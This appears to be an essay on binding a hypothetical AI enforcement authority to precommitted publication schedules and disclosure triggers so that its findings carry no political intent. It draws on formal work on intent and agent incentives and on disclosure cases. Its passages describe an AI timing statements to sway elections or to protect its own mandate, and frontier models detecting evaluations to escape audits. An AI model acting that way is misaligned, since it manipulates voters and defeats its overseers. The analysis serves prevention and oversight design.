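# Precommitted disclosure rules as a way to remove political intent from an AI authority's statements

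## Why an authority that foresees its effects has a problem with speaking

Under a precommitted disclosure rule, an official body decides what it will publish, and when, for each kind of evidence it might later hold. It commits to the rule before it learns the facts, then follows it. Statistics offices and central banks already work partly this way.

Precommitted disclosure rules have a new use when the body adopting them is an AI authority, meaning an AI system with recognised power to enforce rules or issue official findings within a narrow mandate. A system that predicts well can foresee the political effect of each thing it might say, and of saying nothing, so any free choice among statements can be a choice among political outcomes. The proposal aims to prevent political intent by removing that choice. Political intent, which the next section defines exactly, means choosing a statement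 or a silence at least partly because of the political outcome one expects from it. No established literature treats the proposal as a whole, but its parts appear in formal work on intention, the economics of disclosure, legal and political theory, and the practices of institutions that publish by rule.

### Nine days before an election

The inspectorate is a hypothetical AI authority whose only task is to enforce a worldwide ban on engineered pathogens. It reads shipping records, orders for synthetic DNA and human inspectors' reports, and it publishes findings that governments have agreed to treat as official. Nine days before a national election, it finds evidence that a laboratory run by that country's government is breaking the ban. The inspectorate puts the probability of a breach at 80 percent.

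It also has a forecast of the election. It can hardly avoid having one, because enforcing a ban means predicting how governments will react, and a government's reaction depends on who is in it. Three parties are running. If the inspectorate publishes now, voters desert the governing party and the main opposition party takes office. If it publishes after the vote, the governing party wins, but the scandal breaks up its new coalition and a small centre party leads the one that replaces it. If it stays silent, the governing party wins and remains. With invented numbers, its forecast of who leads the government a year later looks like this:

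| What the inspectorate does | Governing party | Opposition party | Centre party |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publishes now | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| Publishes after the vote | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Stays silent | 60% | 30% | 10% |

Nothing in the table concerns pathogens. A human agency might face the same three prospects without knowing it, or with only a director's hunch about them. But the inspectorate has the numbers before it acts, so it chooses among the rows knowingly.

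### Five points of discretion

Discretion here means freedom to choose whether to disclose, what to disclose, when, to whom and in which words. Any one of these choices is enough to move the inspectorate from one row of the table to another, or to a point between them.

Because 80 percent is a middling figure, the authority could honestly publish out of vigilance or hold back out of caution. If it decides to publish, it still has to choose when. One more laboratory test is always defensible, and a test that takes ten days would delay the finding until after the vote. The authority also has to choose what to include. If the forbidden work began six years ago, when the opposition was in power, giving the starting date spreads the blame over two parties, while omitting it puts all the blame on one.

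Political slant is hard to keep out of wording. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or polish social media posts on contested topics while preserving the voice and meaning of the human originals. The models pushed the texts in consistent directions, such as towards gun control and against atheism. In simulations on real network data, the eventual shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the initial tilt. The study didn't test official findings, but the tilt appeared without anyone asking for it, so a sincere instruction to write neutrally is weak protection.

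Finally, the inspectorate has to choose whether to tell the public, the states that signed the ban, a court, or the accused government alone. Notifying the government confidentially may be good enforcement practice, but it also gives one contestant nine days to prepare a defence without its rivals knowing that it needs one.

Staying silent also has a political effect, and it has its own row in the table. Influence is a difference between rows, and nothing in the table identifies one row as free of influence. The governing party does 35 points better if the inspectorate stays silent than if it publishes now. People usually judge omissions more leniently than acts, and a private citizen who keeps a secret through an election campaign has not interfered in it. But that leniency suits someone with no duty to speak and no forecast. The inspectorate exists to report breaches, so voters and governments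 will take its silence as a sign that there is nothing to report, and it knows what will happen when they do. A defender can reply that foreseeing a result differs from aiming at it. That is true, but outside observers cannot tell whether the inspectorate aimed at the result or only foresaw it.

### Why good intentions do not settle the matter

A human agency faced a situation close to the election case in 2004. On 10 October, the Iraqi authorities told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, that looters had taken high explosives from a site under IAEA monitoring. UN News' *Over 340 tons of high explosives missing from Iraq* (2004) put the loss at 195 metric tons of HMX, 141 of RDX and almost six of PETN. The agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, informed the US-led force in Iraq on 15 October and the Security Council on 25 October, eight days before the American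 presidential election. ElBaradei (2004) explained in his letter to the Council that he had told the coalition first so that it could try to recover the explosives before the matter became public, and that the press had now reported it.

Bush administration officials suspected a political motive, according to The New York Sun's *Bush Administration Questions Timing of IAEA Weapons Letter*, and the spokesman for the US mission to the UN called the timing "puzzling". Analysts at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, asked in *Is the U.N. Meddling in the U.S. Presidential Election?* why the Council had heard two weeks after the agency did and only a week before the vote. They added that the administration reportedly opposed a third term for ElBaradei. A Washington Post editorial called him an adversary of the administration who had supplied "easy fodder" to John Kerry's campaign,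 and the IAEA (2004) replied that this misrepresented events. ElBaradei said, in remarks printed by the Sun Journal, that "there is a world out there other than the American election" and that the Iraqi letter had driven the timing.

He may well have been telling the truth, but the dates fit his account and his accusers' equally well. If he had held the letter back until after the vote, Kerry's supporters could have made the opposite accusation with equally good evidence.

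ElBaradei's strongest answer was to the suggestion that he had used a Council briefing on 1 October to set off the affair. He replied, in The New York Sun's *Baradei Concedes Iaea Is in Dark on Fate of Arms*, that he was legally obliged to report every six months. The IAEA report of that date lists earlier reports, including one for every April and October from 1997 onwards. He could point to this schedule to explain the timing on 1 October, but for 25 October he could only give reasons.

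The accusers could also point to a motive, since a man who wants another term has reason to prefer a government that would grant it. An AI system has no career, but the inspectorate needs access to laboratories, money, and the renewal of its mandate, all of which come from governments that answer to voters. If the opposition promises inspectors wider access and the centre party promises to leave the treaty, the inspectorate has a reason to prefer one column of the table. Its narrow mandate doesn't prevent this, because an authority whose only task is to enforce the ban has reason to want governments that let it do so. The same pressure acts less visibly between elections, for example by making it useful to publish popular findings promptly and awkward ones late.

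The usual remedy for suspicions like these about human institutions is oversight, which means questioning officials, reading their papers and replacing them if their answers are poor. In *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that this remedy rests on an assumption that political theory rarely states. The assumption, which Rost calls cognitive comparability, is that those who govern and those they govern share the same kind of mind and can in principle follow each other's reasoning. Central banks, for example, publish minutes, testify before legislatures and can lose their leaders through the appointments process. A bank that is weak on one of these checks may be strong on another, because legislators and their staff economists can judge for themselves whether it has met its inflation target. Rost argues that when an authority is far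 more capable than its overseers, transparency, answerability and sanctions fail together, since all three depend on somebody's ability to evaluate it independently. Such an authority could also anticipate and shape the measures people would use to judge its record.

Rost is considering a system that surpasses every human institution across a broad range of tasks, within a bounded mandate such as treaty verification. The inspectorate's difficulty would arise even if it were much less capable than that. To test its claim that its timing was neutral, an auditor would have to know what the inspectorate predicted and whether the prediction was one of its reasons. If the inspectorate forecasts elections better than any auditor can, the auditor mostly has to take its word.

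Opening up the authority's records might help less than one would hope. A companion paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), compares six existing arrangements for governing AI. Forced disclosure would mostly restore oversight of a simple sentencing tool, but it does much less for frontier models, which can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour accordingly. A single analyst rated the arrangements, and Rost concedes that the sample cannot separate the effect of capability from that of weak institutional design.

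Rost also raises an objection that even perfect auditing would not answer. It draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines domination as holding an unchecked power to interfere, whether or not one uses it. On that view, even a wholly benevolent inspectorate already has too much power over the election if it is free to choose when to disclose.

### What is known about AI and public opinion

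It is uncertain how far an AI authority's statements would move voters, because the main experiments studied chatbots. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a human or an AI persuader, and rate it again. Across four experiments, one of which was about charitable donations instead, and 18,978 conversations, the AI systems were more persuasive than every group of humans. They moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

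The advantage seems to have come from volume. The AI systems replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but that helps little when an election is nine days away.

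Results from ordinary use are much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three treatments: a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, since chatbots cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also finds no evidence of such persuasion outside studies.

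Neither the large effects nor the small ones apply to an official announcement. A typical conversation in the Hackenburg experiments lasted 14 minutes and answered one person's particular doubts, which a press notice does not do. But Velez and colleagues' reason for discounting the large effects does not apply to the inspectorate, because its finding would lead every news bulletin and voters would hear it without having chosen to. The finding would also be news rather than argument. Rival parties would campaign on it and ministers might resign over it, so an authority can have a great deal of influence in this way without any rhetorical skill.

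The closest evidence on plain factual statements comes from *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), in which AI systems talked to people about a conspiracy theory they believed. An AI instructed to persuade lowered belief by 10.9 points out of 100, one instructed only to inform lowered it by 11.6, and one that had to persuade without using facts lowered it by 3.8. In a second experiment, a single tailored message kept about 79 percent of the effect of a full conversation. The experiments measured conspiracy beliefs rather than votes, and the messages addressed each reader's own reasons, but the aim to persuade made no detectable difference to the result. So nobody can infer an authority's intent from the size of its effect, and removing the intent may leave the effect unchanged.

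People seem to care about intent when they learn of it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that showing people a chatbot's persuasive aim together with its exact instructions reduced its influence on all 60 policy issues tested, while a simple label did little. Costello and colleagues found no clear drop when they warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds, though their samples were too small to detect differences below about six or seven points. If learning of intent also reduces the influence of official bodies, people who suspect an authority of having an aim will discount its true findings too.

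### The proposal

The remedy examined here binds the inspectorate in advance through three instruments. A publication schedule fixes release dates regardless of content or elections, for example on the first Monday of every month. A disclosure trigger is a stated condition, such as a probability of breach above a certain level, that makes publication mandatory once the evidence meets it. A rule-based response is an action that automatically follows a published finding, such as an inspection within ten days. Under these rules, the report on the laboratory might still appear four days before the vote and cause the governing party to lose. But the inspectorate would not have picked the date, and anyone could confirm this by checking a calendar, without having to follow the reasoning of a system that reasons better than they do. The instruments come from bodies such as statistics offices and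 central banks, which cannot forecast the political effects of their releases nearly as well as the inspectorate can. Their experience is therefore only partial evidence that the same tools would work for the inspectorate.

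## What it means to choose a statement for its political effect

The proposal is meant to remove political intent, but political effects will remain, so it needs a definition that distinguishes the two. An authority has political intent if it speaks or stays silent at least partly because of the political outcome it expects. Political outcomes include who holds office, how people vote, what they think of parties and governments, whether public order holds, and how much support the authority itself has. "Because" is the difficult word in this definition, and the most useful account of it comes from computer science.

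### A test for intent

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intent by comparing the action an agent chose with an alternative it rejected. The agent intended an outcome of its action if the alternative would have been just as good for the agent had it been guaranteed to produce that outcome too. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the payment, because he would have no reason to light the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. But he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car, although he knew the fire would do so.

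The test covers means as well as ends. A robot sent for coffee has to find beans, work the machine and stop anyone from switching it off too soon. It intends each of these steps, because it would skip any step that was going to happen anyway.

Whether the inspectorate intends to affect the election depends on why it publishes now. Suppose it does so because the finding is ready and inspectors can then enter the laboratory sooner. If publishing after the vote were guaranteed to produce the same election result, the inspectorate would still rather publish now, because waiting would delay the inspection. It therefore did not intend the election result, even though it forecast that the opposition's chances would be 60 percent if it published now and only 25 percent if it published after the vote.

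Now suppose the inspectorate publishes because the opposition has promised inspectors wider access. If the opposition were guaranteed the same 60 percent even after a delay, the inspectorate would have no reason to hurry, which shows that it intended the opposition's gain.

Silence can also be chosen for its political effect. Suppose the inspectorate forecasts that publishing would cause riots, and it stays silent to prevent them. If publishing were certain not to cause riots, it would be at least as good as silence, so the inspectorate intended the calm. This is political intent even if the motive is decent. Silence also leaves the governing party's chances 35 points higher than immediate publication would, but in this version that is only a side effect. Guaranteeing the party the same chances after publication would not prevent the riots, so the inspectorate would still have its reason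 to stay silent.

In the last version, the inspectorate has no preference among the parties and expects no unrest. But its mandate comes up for renewal next year, and it expects that a dramatic finding just before an election would win enough public support to make renewal safe. It would have no reason to publish before the election if a later, quieter publication were certain to win the same support, so it intends the rise in support as a means of continuing to enforce the ban. Its good motive does not change this. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) cites an English case from 1960 in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court found that he had still intended to corrupt a public official. An authority can be impartial between parties and care only about its assigned task, and still choose its statements for their political effect.

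### When there is more than one reason

Motives are usually mixed, and guaranteeing a single outcome can then fail to reveal them. Ward and colleagues describe Alice, who gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and reduce her tax bill. None of these benefits alone would persuade her to give. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter, which she doesn't care about.

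The refined definition therefore tests whether an alternative would have been at least as good if a set of outcomes were guaranteed together. EU(a) is the expected utility of the chosen action a, and EU(a′; Y) is the expected utility of an alternative a′ when every outcome in the set Y is fixed as a would have produced it. The agent intended an outcome if it belongs to some set Y for which EU(a) ≤ EU(a′; Y), and no smaller set within Y satisfies the same inequality. The second condition excludes outcomes that aren't needed to satisfy the inequality, such as the newsletter.

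Suppose, with invented numbers, that the inspectorate counts the risk of publishing now as −4 units, because a finding held with 80 percent confidence may be wrong, and counts waiting as 0. The table shows different values the inspectorate might place on an early inspection and on the opposition's gain.

| Value of early inspection | Value of opposition's gain | Publishing now | Waiting, with opposition's gain guaranteed | Waiting, with early inspection guaranteed | Did it intend the opposition's gain? |
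| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | No |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 6 | Yes, together with the inspection |

With values of 6 and 5, either reason would have been enough on its own. Guaranteeing only one of the two effects still leaves publishing better than waiting, but guaranteeing both makes waiting better, by 11 to 7. The inspectorate therefore intended both effects. Showing that its official reason would have been enough doesn't show that it had no political intent.

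When an early inspection is worth 6 and the political preference is worth 2, the preference is neither necessary nor sufficient for the decision to publish, so the test disregards it. If the value of the inspection falls to 3, the same preference counts as intent, because without it publishing would be worth less than waiting. A slight political preference therefore changes the decision only when the official reasons for and against publishing are closely balanced. Findings at 80 percent tend to produce such cases.

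Finally, to account for chance, Ward and colleagues add that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only in circumstances where its action makes the difference. If the opposition was going to win whatever the inspectorate published, the inspectorate did not intentionally cause the victory. But an agent can intend an outcome that is unlikely. Ashton gives the example of an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss, and who intends the death if he hits. An authority can likewise time a finding to swing an election even if it will probably fail.

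### Following the causal path

Ward and colleagues also give a criterion that needs no numbers. It uses a diagram of the decision in which arrows stand for causal influence and one node stands for the agent's utility. They prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through the outcome, to its utility. Bob's fire leads to the payment, which leads to his utility. The fire also leads to the loss of Alice's car, but no path leads from that loss to Bob's utility, so he cannot intend that loss. When a path does exist, some probabilities and utilities would make the agent intend the outcome, but the path alone does not prove that this agent did.

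Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) had already proved the same criterion in *Agent Incentives* for what they call an instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive over a variable if controlling the variable is a way of changing the agent's utility. The incentive concerns what optimal choices could exploit, while intent concerns the reasons behind a particular choice. An authority with no path from its statements through politics to its goals can have neither political intent nor an instrumental control incentive over politics.

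The inspectorate has such a path even though its task is narrow. Its statements affect public opinion, public opinion affects whether its mandate is renewed, and it cannot enforce the ban without a mandate.

Whether a result counts as intended also depends on which alternatives the action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), whose definition of intention Ward and colleagues build on, make these alternatives an explicit part of their analysis in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They imagine a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intended both results if the alternative was not working, but only to impress her if the alternative was another job at the same pay. Similarly, an inspectorate that publishes now might appear to have intended only to expose the breach when the alternative is permanent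 silence, but might turn out to have intended to affect the vote when the alternative is publishing ten days later. An audit that never considers nearby dates could therefore miss political intent.

### Inferring intent from behaviour

An auditor who cannot read the inspectorate's reasons might still observe what it does when the facts change. Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of their test, in which the observer arranges for an outcome to happen anyway and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They tried this on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, by telling it to make a user say "banana". When the user asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It gave no hints when the question already mentioned a banana, but still gave them when the question mentioned an apple instead. An auditor could similarly give the inspectorate a simulated case in which the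 election is already over. If the inspectorate then chose a different date, the vote would appear to have been among its reasons.

But changing one fact can change more than the observer intended. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may have led the model to identify what it was translating, or changed how it balanced helpfulness against harm. They prove that the test matches the original definition only for agents that respond optimally to every such change and depart from the alternative only when doing so is strictly better.

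A newer benchmark, *Instrumental Choices* (2026), controls the comparison more tightly. It puts the temptation in documents, logs and deadlines instead of the instructions, and includes a pair of cases that both permit a shortcut, though the shortcut is useful in only one. If behaviour differs between the two, this suggests that the shortcut's usefulness is the reason. An inspectorate that can recognise a simulated election could still defeat such a test.

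### Effects that the authority foresees but does not aim at

When the inspectorate publishes because its finding is ready, it still knows that doing so may put the government out of office. The doctrine of double effect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces to Thomas Aquinas, gives moral weight to the difference between foreseeing an effect and intending it. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even where it would be wrong to cause that harm as a means to the same end. In the standard example, the doctrine condemns a bomber who kills civilians to break the enemy's morale, but may permit one who attacks a military target knowing that just as many civilians will die.

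It does not excuse every side effect. The good must be great enough to offset the harm, and plausible versions also require agents to keep the harm as small as they can. But to meet this second requirement, the inspectorate would have to consult its political forecast and choose the date that disturbed the vote least. The effect on the vote would then be one of its reasons for choosing that date, so an authority that spares elections case by case has political intent, even if it means well.

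Philosophers have also found it hard to distinguish side effects from means when the two are very closely connected. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show how this problem affects the formal definitions. In one version of the trolley problem, an agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits and kills a man and stops before reaching five others. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, the agent intended only the collision, but if one variable covers both, the agent intended the death. The same problem arises if the inspectorate publishes so that public anger will force the government to open the laboratory, because nine days before a vote, anger at a government is nearly the same thing as lost votes. The list of political outcomes above includes what people think of governments, so it counts this motive as political, but it also makes all enforcement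 by public shaming political. If an inspection followed automatically from a finding, the inspectorate would not need the public's anger.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. If a statement loses a party votes, that party's supporters may therefore sincerely believe the loss was intended, while the winners see it as a side effect.

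Some writers reject the distinction between intending an effect and foreseeing it when the agent is confident of the effect. Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) argues that in exact moral and legal discussion "intention" should cover every consequence the agent foresees as certain or probable. English law applies a narrower version of this view. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) discusses a man who puts a bomb on his own aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers, and under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition he does not intend to. The law calls such results obliquely intended. Judges in England and Wales direct juries that they may infer intent only if they are sure that death or serious harm was virtually certain and that the defendant knew it. The American Model Penal Code has a separate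 category, acting "knowingly", for results of which a person is practically certain.

Under Ashton's formula, a side effect is obliquely intended if its probability exceeds a set threshold, either given the action or given that the agent's plan succeeds. The second condition covers a bomber whose device has only a 1.5 percent chance of exploding, because the passengers die whenever the plan works. The formula does not refer to the agent's goals, which would make it easier to apply to an AI system.

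A 60 percent chance that the opposition takes office falls well short of virtual certainty, so the inspectorate would not have obliquely intended that result. But the better it predicts, the more side effects pass the threshold, and a perfect forecaster would obliquely intend every political consequence of whatever it published. If omissions count, it would also obliquely intend every political consequence of staying silent. A standard that rules out every option is no help in choosing between them, and no disclosure rule could meet it. Political intent therefore means direct intent here. The objection still holds as a point about responsibility, since whoever adopts a rule knowing that it will sometimes bring down a government has to answer for that.

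### How a rule removes intent from the statement

An inspectorate with discretion can base its statement on the evidence, the date and its forecast of what each possible statement would do. Under a disclosure rule, the statement s depends only on the evidence e and the date t, so s = f(e, t), where f is a function fixed before anyone knows the facts to which it will apply. For example, the rule might require a standard notice, on the first Monday of each month, about every laboratory with at least a 75 percent probability of breach. The laboratory in the election case has an 80 percent probability, so the notice appears on the coming Monday, four days before the vote. The same notice would appear that morning even if it were forecast to help the governing party instead.

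Everitt and colleagues say that a decision "responds" to a variable if setting that variable to a different value would sometimes change the decision. Under the rule, the statement does not respond to the political forecast. Anyone who has f, the evidence and the date can recompute the statement and compare it with what the inspectorate published.

Under the rule, a statement can still affect the mandate by influencing public opinion, and the inspectorate may still gain from a popular finding. But the rule removes the inspectorate's choice of which notice to issue. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count an action as intended only if the agent had at least one other action available, which is why we don't say that a person with epilepsy intends a seizure. An inspectorate bound by the rule has no other notice to choose from on Monday morning, so it does not select this one for its effect on the vote.

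### Training the authority to disregard politics

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a method that leaves the decision in place and changes what the agent can gain from it. They call a part of the world "delicate" if its proper condition is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily do harm there. Political beliefs are one of their examples, because it may be unethical for designers to rank them at all. They compare such restrictions to the role of judges who must apply the law without regard to its political consequences.

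The designers pick a default action and estimate how the delicate part of the world would develop under it. They then score every action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed that way whatever the agent did, and train the agent on these scores. With silence as the default, the inspectorate would evaluate all three of its options using its forecast for silence, which gives the governing party a 60 percent chance of leading the government a year later, the opposition 30 percent and the centre party 10 percent. The scores would then reflect how soon inspectors reach the laboratory under each option, but not how the option affects who governs. Favouring a friendly party would not raise an option's score, nor would courting public support if the designers had also listed that support as delicate.

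A toy experiment shows the intended behaviour. An agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent trained as if the person always stayed on the path gains nothing by pushing, so it goes the long way round. If the person falls into the river by accident, this agent does take the short path. An inspectorate trained in this way could adapt to a new government without having tried to bring it to power.

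Such an agent may still change the delicate state by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require stability, meaning that actions not aimed at the delicate state are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and are pulled in different directions by many influences. That is plausible for convictions formed over years, but much less so for the outcome of an election nine days away, when the governing party has a 60 percent chance of winning if the authority stays silent and a 25 percent chance if it publishes one honest finding.

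Their second experiment covers a case without stability, a simulated recommendation service whose users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. The new training slowed this drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. A disclosure rule has the same limitation because it also leaves the side effects in place.

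The scores are also hard to estimate. Beyond a single time step, experiments cannot measure an effect along only some causal paths. Nobody can publish a finding and also observe the same electorate without that finding. Designers can calculate the effect in a simulation or by making extra assumptions, but they also need a correct causal diagram, a way to observe beliefs, and a moral decision about what counts as delicate. A simulation for the inspectorate would have to forecast elections about as well as the inspectorate does, so outsiders would struggle to check it.

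Later work has questioned how this approach is described and how much it covers. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes a family of methods that "hide" incentives, for example by having a system optimise with a deliberately inaccurate causal model in which its outputs do not affect parts of a person's state. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses a broader notion of influence incentives, which includes some effects that Everitt and colleagues' definition would exclude as accidental side effects of optimisation. Under that notion, this kind of training removes less than it appears to.

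*MONA* (2025) limits how far ahead an agent optimises. The agent learns from the immediate reward for each step and from an overseer's approval score, which accounts for later consequences. The paper uses the path criterion to prove that the agent has a control incentive over the current state and those two rewards but not over any later state, so it would have no such incentive over next week's election. Political aims could still influence the agent through the approval score, because an overseer who cared about the election could approve of statements that helped one side.

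A disclosure rule is easier to trust than any of these training methods because people can check its output without knowing what the system learned. But a trained authority would keep its ability to judge cases that nobody foresaw.

### Where intent can survive

A disclosure rule determines the statement once the evidence and the date are given, so political intent can enter in only three places. One is the choice of rule, since whoever sets a threshold or a calendar may foresee whom it will tend to favour.

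Political intent can also enter through the way the rule's inputs are produced. Everitt and colleagues describe a university that predicts applicants' grades from their high school, without seeing their race. Race still affects the predictions because it affects which school a student attends. Similarly, a political forecast that isn't an input to the rule will still affect the result if the inspectorate lets it influence whether it reports the probability of a breach as 74 percent or 76.

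The last is the decision to comply with the rule. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that whether a man with a gun to his head acts intentionally depends on whether refusing counts as one of his options. If the inspectorate can withhold Monday's notice, it is choosing to publish, and it can make that choice with the election in mind.

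## Fixed publication schedules

A publication schedule removes an authority's choice of when to publish, and much of its choice of whether to publish. If the inspectorate must publish a notice on the first Monday of every month, it can hide a finding only by leaving it out of a notice, and later evidence can reveal the omission. Silence on any other day means nothing, because no notice is due. But the inspectorate still chooses what the notice contains, how to word it and which finding to put first.

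### How people use the freedom to choose a date

Eleven days before the 2016 US presidential election, FBI director James Comey announced that his agency was reopening its investigation of Hillary Clinton's emails. He wrote that he had learned of the new material only the day before, but his critics said the FBI had had it for weeks. *When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2017) starts from this case and models when people release damaging information.

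In the model, an opposition party may find a scandal about a candidate at a random time before an election. The party knows whether the story is true, but voters do not. The party can release the story at once, later or never, and wants voters to believe the story on election day. An early release gives everyone more time to check the story, which helps the party if the story is true and hurts it if the story is false.

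In the equilibrium that Gratton and colleagues single out, parties release true stories as soon as they find them, and release false ones later on average, and sometimes never. Voters give early stories more credit, by just enough to offset the greater risk that an early false story is exposed. True and false stories can't keep coming out at the same times, because voters would then infer nothing from the date, and a party with a false story would wait until there was no time left to check it. Early stories can't all be true either, because voters would then believe them completely, and parties with false stories would release them early too.

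One version of the model makes this exact. Scrutiny can expose a false story at any moment, at a rate λ, but can never prove a true one. A false story released on day t survives until election day T with probability d = e^(−λ(T−t)). Let μ(t) be the voters' belief in a story on the day it appears, and μ(T) their belief on election day if nothing has appeared. Once false stories start to come out, a party holding one must expect the same result from every date:

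d · μ(t) / (μ(t) + (1 − μ(t)) · d) = μ(T)

The table shows three dates that satisfy this condition, using an invented value of 20 percent for μ(T).

| Release date | Chance that a false story survives | Belief on release | Final belief if nobody exposes the story | Average final belief if the story is false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 25% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Later | 50% | 25% | 40% | 20% |
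| Election day | 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A party with a false story gains nothing by choosing one date over another, but a party with a true story does best by releasing it early, because nobody can show it to be false.

Gratton and colleagues compared this prediction with 15 scandals from the first terms of five American presidents between 1977 and 2008, dated by their first mention in The Washington Post. They classed a scandal as real if later evidence confirmed damaging conduct by the president, his family or his appointees, and as fake if a libel suit succeeded or all the politicians involved cleared their names. Most of the fake scandals appeared in the last three months before the election, while the real ones were spread over the whole term. The sample is very small, and the difference in timing is not statistically significant over full terms (p = 0.114), though it is over the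 last 60 weeks, which contain ten of the scandals (p = 0.003).

They also looked at initial public offerings, where the company can influence how long investors have to study the offer. Among American offerings from 1983 to 2016, companies that later underperformed the market had given investors less time. The pattern appeared in 529 offerings judged after three years and in 403 judged after five, but only the five-year results matched the precise ordering the model predicts. The researchers concede that weak companies may simply have needed money sooner.

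The model implies that if an honest authority can choose its publication dates, sensible voters will discount a true finding that happens to arrive nine days before a vote, because they can't tell whether the authority held it back. A fixed schedule removes that reason for discounting it, but the authority can no longer demonstrate good faith by publishing early. A scheduled notice may also appear only four days before a vote, which leaves little time to check it.

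Listed American companies report earnings every quarter but choose the day and hour. In *Market (In)Attention and the Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements*, deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock (2015) examined more than 120,000 of these reports. Relative to analysts' forecasts, earnings were 70 percent lower when companies reported after the market had closed, 100 percent lower on the busiest reporting days than on the slowest, and 190 percent lower on Fridays.

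They measured attention at these times by counting news articles, Google searches and downloads of the companies' filings, and by timing how fast analysts revised their forecasts. There were 12 percent fewer articles and 30 percent fewer downloads on the busiest days, and 7 and 19 percent fewer after hours. But attention was no lower on Fridays than on other days, and share prices fell when a company announced that it would report on a Friday, perhaps because investors suspected it had bad news to hide.

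In an earlier study, *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements*, DellaVigna and Pollet found that prices reacted more slowly to Friday announcements and trading volume was 10 percent lower, and they concluded that investors were distracted. deHaan and colleagues measured attention more directly, so their result is probably more reliable. They suggest that managers who choose Fridays are either wrong about attention or have some other motive. If the managers are wrong, they are still timing bad news to avoid attention, and anyone who checked only whether attention fell would miss that intent.

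Such managers are hard to catch because 81.6 percent of companies change the weekday of their report at least once in any given year, mostly for innocent reasons such as executives' scheduling conflicts. deHaan told Simmons (2014), in *Ed deHaan*, that this leaves strategic changes "a big enough pool to hide in". More than a third of public companies keep to a fixed calendar pattern, according to MIT Sloan, but apparently because changing the date is inconvenient.

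A schedule can keep intent out of the timing of an authority's statements only if the authority sets the dates before it knows the facts. Announcing the dates in advance is not enough. Companies typically announce their earnings dates two weeks ahead, but 88 percent set the date after the quarter has ended, when most of them probably know roughly what they will report. DeHaan and colleagues found that shorter notice went with worse news.

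### The American rules for economic statistics

American statistical agencies follow a schedule of this stricter kind. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal statistics, set the rules in its *Statistical Policy Directive on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation of Principal Federal Economic Indicators* (1985), usually called Directive No. 3. The rules apply to a list of figures, such as unemployment and inflation, that can move markets and that people may use to judge the government.

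The last report of each year must give the date and time of every report in the following year. Nobody in December knows what the unemployment rate will be the following October, so an agency cannot choose the October date to suit the figure. The agency must publish at one or two fixed times of day. It may change a date only in special, unforeseen circumstances, and must announce and explain the change as soon as it knows the change is unavoidable.

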